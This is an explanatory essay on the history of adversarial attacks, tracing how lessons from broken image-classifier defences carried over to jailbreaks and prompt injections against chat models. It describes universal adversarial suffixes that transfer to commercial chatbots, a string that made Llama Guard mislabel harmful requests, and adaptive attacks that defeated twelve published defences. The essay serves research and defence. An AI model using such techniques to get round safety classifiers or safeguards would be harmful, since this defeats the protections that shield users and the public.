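It is unclear whether anyone in image robustness predicted before ChatGPT that ordinary persuasion would be the main way to attack language models. The closest statement came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of Ganguli's co-authors, who was not an image-robustness researcher. A week after Willison named prompt injection, Clark (2022) recalled in *Import AI 303* how hard adversarial examples for images had been to fix. "The same thing is going to be true of generative models," Clark wrote, especially language models such as GPT-3.

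Clark explicitly predicted, based on the history of image attacks, that prompt injection would be hard to stop. People had already shown that it worked, so the forecast was only about how hard it would be to prevent. Clark didn't compare persuasion with attacks found by gradient search.

Brown, Olsson and Fort had experience with image attacks when they co-wrote an August 2022 study with Ganguli and others, in which people attacked chatbots through ordinary conversation. They described the attacks that algorithms find, which are often unintelligible, as "a different kind of attack". They considered plain-language attacks important enough to collect almost 39,000 of them, but did not predict whether these or the algorithmic attacks would do more damage to later chat models.

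## What happened when the same researchers attacked chat models?

In June 2023, the researchers' optimised text attacks mostly failed against an aligned chat model, while their attacks through images always worked. Within weeks, a better text attack succeeded and transferred to commercial chatbots. But in 2025, people writing prompts by hand still did better than automated attacks, whereas automated attacks had done better against image classifiers.

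### A record of broken defences

Several of these researchers were already known for showing that other people's defences did not work. Between 2017 and 2020, Carlini co-wrote three papers that examined 32 defences for image classifiers and similar models. At least 30 failed wholly or partly.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting and rejecting attacked images. Even against an attacker who did not know a detector was in use, six of the ten did significantly worse than their designers had believed. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

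One detector caught 98.5% of attacked digits when the attacker did not know about it, but an attacker who did know succeeded every time with changes only about 10% larger. On colour photographs, where its designers had not claimed it worked, the detector had to reject 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of attacked ones.

The following year, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven made the gradient useless to an attacker, sometimes by accident. The classifiers were still easy to fool, but the usual attacks could no longer find the errors. For example, some defences cleaned up each image before classifying it, using a step that has no gradient. Since the cleaned image looked much like the original, an attacker could calculate the gradient as if the step had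 done nothing.

Attacks adapted in ways like this broke one of the seven defences partly and six completely, leaving those six with accuracies between 0% and 9%. Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on hidden gradients, and it kept its 47% accuracy on colour photographs.

Researchers responded by testing their defences more carefully. Almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then attacked 13 recent defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them, although almost all had already been tested against adaptive attacks. They had picked the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't show what share of all defences would fail. Every group of defenders who replied to them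 accepted that the attacks worked.

### Why weak tests kept recurring

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break these defences. They called the problem "methodological rather than technical". Defenders often ran an attack that had broken an earlier defence and did not adapt it to their own. Some also had their attack maximise a quantity that did not reliably indicate whether the classifier was wrong, so even an attack that fully maximised it could have missed errors.

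Tramèr and colleagues thought papers like their own might be partly to blame. Such papers usually presented a successful attack without explaining how the researchers had found it or which attempts had failed. This time they described the whole process for each defence. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had tried, but no single attack would have beaten all 13 defences. They concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own attack.

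Athalye and colleagues had also pointed out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does. A defender who stops after a few failed attacks therefore has very little evidence that the defense works.

### The first text attacks on chat models

Carlini and colleagues applied this experience to chat models in June 2023. Developers had trained these models to be harmless to ordinary users, and the researchers wanted to know whether they would stay harmless when someone searched for the worst possible input.

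They tried two existing automated attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on three models. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens to the user's side of a conversation and succeeded if the model produced a chosen toxic word or phrase. The table shows the results for ARCA, the stronger attack.

| Model | Training | Success with tokens before the question | Success with tokens after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
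| GPT-2 | Neither chat nor alignment | 67% | 84% |
| LLaMA | Chat only | 2% | 61% |
| Vicuna | Chat and alignment | 6% | 8% |

GBDA succeeded at most 16% of the time, and at most 1% of the time against Vicuna. Another attack's success rate fell from 61% on LLaMA to 8% on Vicuna, which made alignment training look like a good defence because Vicuna is a version of LLaMA.

After years of watching defences survive weak attacks, Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks. They made puzzles for GPT-2 in which the attacker had to find a short text that would make the model produce a particular unlikely word. They had already found a solution to each puzzle by brute force, so any failure was due to the attack. ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. GBDA solved 3.1%, and 9.5% with the extra tokens.

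An attack that misses nearly nine out of ten solutions known to exist cannot show that a model is secure. Vicuna might have been robust, or the attacks might have been too weak to show whether it was.

The researchers also attacked chat models that accept pictures. Because pixels can be changed gradually, the researchers could use the standard attack on image classifiers almost unaltered. It made all four systems they tested produce the chosen toxic text every time. The changes to the pictures were small, although the attack didn't require them to be. One system, LLaVA, needed changes only about a fifth to a third as large as those the others needed, so details of a model's design affected how much a picture had to change.

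The harmful answers were not very useful. One model gave advice on getting away with murder that Carlini and colleagues called "rather poor". They expected a more capable model might give more dangerous advice if the same attack worked on it.

They then conjectured that a better text attack could make an aligned text-only model produce harmful output, mainly because models that accept images convert a picture into the same kind of vectors that they use for words. If some vectors can make the language model misbehave, some sequences of words might do so too. This doesn't necessarily follow, because an image can produce vectors that match no words. But the puzzles had shown that existing searches missed many attacks.

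### A better text attack

The conjecture proved correct within weeks. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) reported an automated attack that found strings of tokens to add to a harmful request. The same string worked on many requests, much like the GPT-2 trigger from Wallace and colleagues, but it also had to overcome a model's training to refuse. Carlini and Milad Nasr co-wrote both the June and July papers, so the conjecture may have been less speculative than it looks.

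The method combined other researchers' published ideas, including HotFlip's way of ranking token swaps. A string optimised on 25 harmful requests made Vicuna comply with 98% of 100 new ones, and another made Llama 2, Meta's aligned chat model, comply with 84%. An older method called AutoPrompt also reached 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama 2. GBDA, which had failed in June, reached 6% on Vicuna and 0% on Llama 2.

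AutoPrompt's success on Vicuna suggests that a better search was only part of the explanation. The goal had also become easier, because an attack counted as a success if the model made any reasonable attempt to help. When the attacker needed Vicuna to produce an exact harmful sentence, AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time and the new method 88%.

Zou and colleagues then sent strings built against small open models to commercial chatbots, whose weights they could not see. They used 388 harmful requests.

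| Chatbot | Request alone | With one string built against four open models | With whichever of four strings worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The figures for PaLM-2 slightly favor the attacker, because the researchers checked eight replies to each request and counted the attack as a success if any of them complied.

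These results strongly support the older expectation that attacks would transfer. Papernot and colleagues showed in 2016 that images built against one classifier could fool others with different designs. The 2021 Stanford report warned that an attack on a foundation model might spread to the applications built on it. Zou and colleagues went further than that warning by finding transfer between models from different companies. Their finding also removes some of the doubt raised by Liu's work on images, where attacks aimed at a chosen label rarely transferred.

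Transfer was very uneven, though, and newer models seemed to resist it better. Zou and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from this. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, and image researchers knew that attacks transfer unusually well between a model and a copy trained on its outputs. The high success rates against OpenAI's models might therefore not mean that those models were less robust. Claude's chat interface also appeared to filter requests before they reached the model, and the researchers got past Claude 2 in some cases by adding a step written by hand.

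Plain language also helped the attacks on GPT-3.5. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that the strings had failed on, and nearly all of them then worked. Even so, Zou and colleagues suspected that automated attacks would matter more in the long run, because they thought such attacks were much faster and more effective than manual ones.

They also asked why nobody had tried this fairly simple method earlier. Their best guess was that researchers who attacked text had mostly worked on classifiers, where an attacker must not change what the text means. Adding unreadable junk to a film review proves little, because the review may no longer have a clear label. But a chat model should refuse a harmful request whatever text comes after it. If their guess is right, the rules of the standard game helped delay the discovery of attacks on chat models, which fits the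 sceptics' complaint that those rules had narrowed the field.

### Kolter's return to the subject

Kolter, one of the co-authors, had worked for years on defences for image classifiers. In a talk that December, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) joked about having nearly escaped the subject: "just when you think you're out, they pull you back in". Kolter then asked ChatGPT live on stage how to hotwire a car, and it refused. Kolter had warned the audience that adding one of the strings worked only about half the time, but with one added, ChatGPT wrote a tutorial on the first attempt.

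Kolter was not surprised that someone with full access to a model could break it, since that had been true of image classifiers for a decade. He was surprised that the attacks also worked on other models. He guessed that the cause was similar training data rather than similar designs, citing work on non-robust features by Ilyas and colleagues in Mądry's group. On this view, a string that looks like nonsense to people may still contain patterns that any model trained on the same parts of the web has learned. Kolter presented this as a hypothesis and had not tested it.

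Some of the strings did make sense. The search occasionally rediscovered a phrase that people had already used in jailbreaks, although it began with arbitrary text and followed very noisy gradients. This gave Kolter a little hope, because it suggested there might be fewer effective attacks than you would expect from the number of possible strings.

Kolter was not very worried about chatbots that explain how to steal cars, because people can find worse on the internet. He saw more danger in larger systems that use language models to process text from strangers, where an attack could work as a prompt injection. Moderation tools were also vulnerable. Two days before the talk, Meta released Llama Guard, a language model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. Later that day, Kolter's group found a string that made it label harmful requests as safe. Kolter acknowledged that Meta had not designed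 it to resist such attacks, but people who write harmful requests have an obvious reason to try them.

Kolter was "quite confident" that ten years of work on defending image classifiers had produced little progress. Some methods helped, but they made the classifier so much worse at its ordinary job that no one wanted to use them. Kolter suspected that OpenAI had recently run into the same problem. For a while, ChatGPT would begin answering an attacked request and then withdraw the answer, but it later stopped withdrawing them. Kolter guessed that OpenAI had added a filter and then removed it because it interfered with normal use, but could not confirm this.

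### Nine thousand papers

Carlini gave alignment researchers a similar warning in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), saying that image-robustness researchers had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem.

The talk included a recorded demonstration on a defence that a top computer security conference had published that year. The classifier correctly labelled 92% of ordinary images. When Carlini ran the defenders' own attack on a sample of images, the classifier's accuracy rose to 100%. An attack that makes a classifier more accurate is not working. Athalye and colleagues had listed similar warning signs six years earlier. Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

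A single bad paper is weak evidence about a whole field, so Carlini also showed the field's best results. By 2020, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had been rising so steadily that someone could have predicted it would reach about 90% by 2024, but progress levelled off soon afterwards.

Carlini found this especially discouraging because image defences are unusually easy to check. Gradient descent can find a classifier's errors automatically, while people find the bugs in ordinary software one by one. Carlini expected researchers to do worse with language models if they kept getting this easier case wrong.

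Carlini's main advice was to avoid any safety problem that is "a strict superset of the adversarial example problem", meaning one that can't be solved without also solving adversarial examples. "Because if it is, you're going to lose," he said. A developer takes on such a problem by promising that a chat model will never give bomb instructions, whatever text or pictures anyone sends it. Promising only that the model will not deceive ordinary users may avoid this, because those users aren't searching for its worst failures.

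Carlini still thought it useful to imagine an attacker in cases like that. If someone trying to make a model deceive people cannot do it, the model is very unlikely to deceive people by chance. But a model that attackers can break may still be safe enough where there are no attackers, since Szegedy and colleagues had found that attacks caused errors that much stronger random noise did not. Carlini said there were many ways to choose a more manageable problem, but did not suggest any in the talk.

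### Why progress became harder to measure

Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, developed this warning into a longer argument in 2025. ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, published a version in 2026 under the title *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The paper compares six areas of research and identifies seven difficulties that language models have created or made worse. Jailbreak research faces six of them, and research on data poisoning faces all seven.

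Some of the difficulties affect how researchers measure whether attacks succeed. For example, the language model used to judge whether a reply is harmful makes mistakes. Suppose a chat model gives 100 harmful replies and the judge labels only 80 of them harmful. A defence that filters replies in the same way as the judge will block exactly those 80. The measured number of successful attacks will then be zero, although 20 harmful replies got through.

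Commercial models are also hard to study because companies update them without saying so. A researcher who cannot repeat last month's attack may not know whether the defence improved or the company just blocked one string. Kolter thought companies had done little more than block specific strings after Zou's paper came out.

Rando and colleagues respond to the objection that newer models are clearly harder to attack than older ones by accepting that this may generally be true, but they think it mostly reflects fewer failures under typical attacks. In their view, developers have "barely improved" how models behave under the worst attacks, and most models still produce harmful text when attacked. Part of their complaint is that it is hard to prove either side right without reliable tests.

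### Twelve more defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested that complaint by attacking 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team included Tramèr and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They used several kinds of automated attack, adapted to each defence, and ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

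The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero. MetaSecAlign's, for example, was 2% on a standard set of attacks. When Nasr and colleagues ran the standard attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, as few as 1% succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded far more often.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | above 95% |
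| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector | above 90% for each |
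| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden test task | above 80% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted for the user's. The attack got past the defence in every case.

Several people who had broken earlier defences helped to build these, so knowing the history evidently did not make a sound defence easy to design. Wagner, who co-wrote the 2017 and 2018 papers on image defences, also co-wrote StruQ and MetaSecAlign, and Andy Zou led the work on Circuit Breakers.

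The three defences that trained the model against attacks used weak attacks or ones prepared in advance, an old mistake from image research. Adversarial training had worked reasonably well for image classifiers only when the program kept searching for new attacks as the model learned, as in Mądry's method.

Nasr and colleagues thought testing had become worse than it was a decade earlier. Many researchers now checked a defence only against a fixed list of old jailbreaks. Others ran a general-purpose attack such as Zou's without adapting it to the defence. Tramèr and colleagues had criticised similar habits in 2020.

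The contest showed the clearest difference from attacks on image classifiers, where a simple program had been far better than any person. On a selected group of tasks and defences, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. This compares one program with the best efforts of a crowd, so it doesn't mean that a typical person would beat the program.

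Nasr and colleagues concluded that researchers had treated language models too much like image classifiers, and that attacking them was closer to ordinary computer security, where skilled people find most of the serious flaws. That counts against the suspicion Zou and colleagues had in 2023 that automated attacks would overtake people. Kolter went further that December, saying that optimisation "should be strictly better than manual engineering" and that the current methods weren't good enough yet. Two years later the methods still weren't good enough, although Nasr and colleagues found their automated attacks promising.

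The study tested only whether attackers with plenty of computing power could succeed, and deliberately did not measure how difficult the attacks were. Nasr and colleagues accepted that detectors were useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers, though adding more of them did not solve the underlying problem.

### What layered safeguards cost an attacker

For a company, it may be enough to make attacks too slow or expensive for most people, and there is good evidence that combining several safeguards can do this. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that guard a chat model and that people spent thousands of hours trying to defeat. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, combined several kinds of classifier in a cheaper system for everyday use, and had British and American government testers attack versions of it. UKTN's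 *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reported that the time the UK AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak, which gets around a model's safety rules in general, rose roughly 40-fold across the industry, from minutes to several hours. The institute could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. A richer or more patient attacker might still find jailbreaks in a model that withstands such a test, but the gap between the four shows that developers can make attacks much more expensive.
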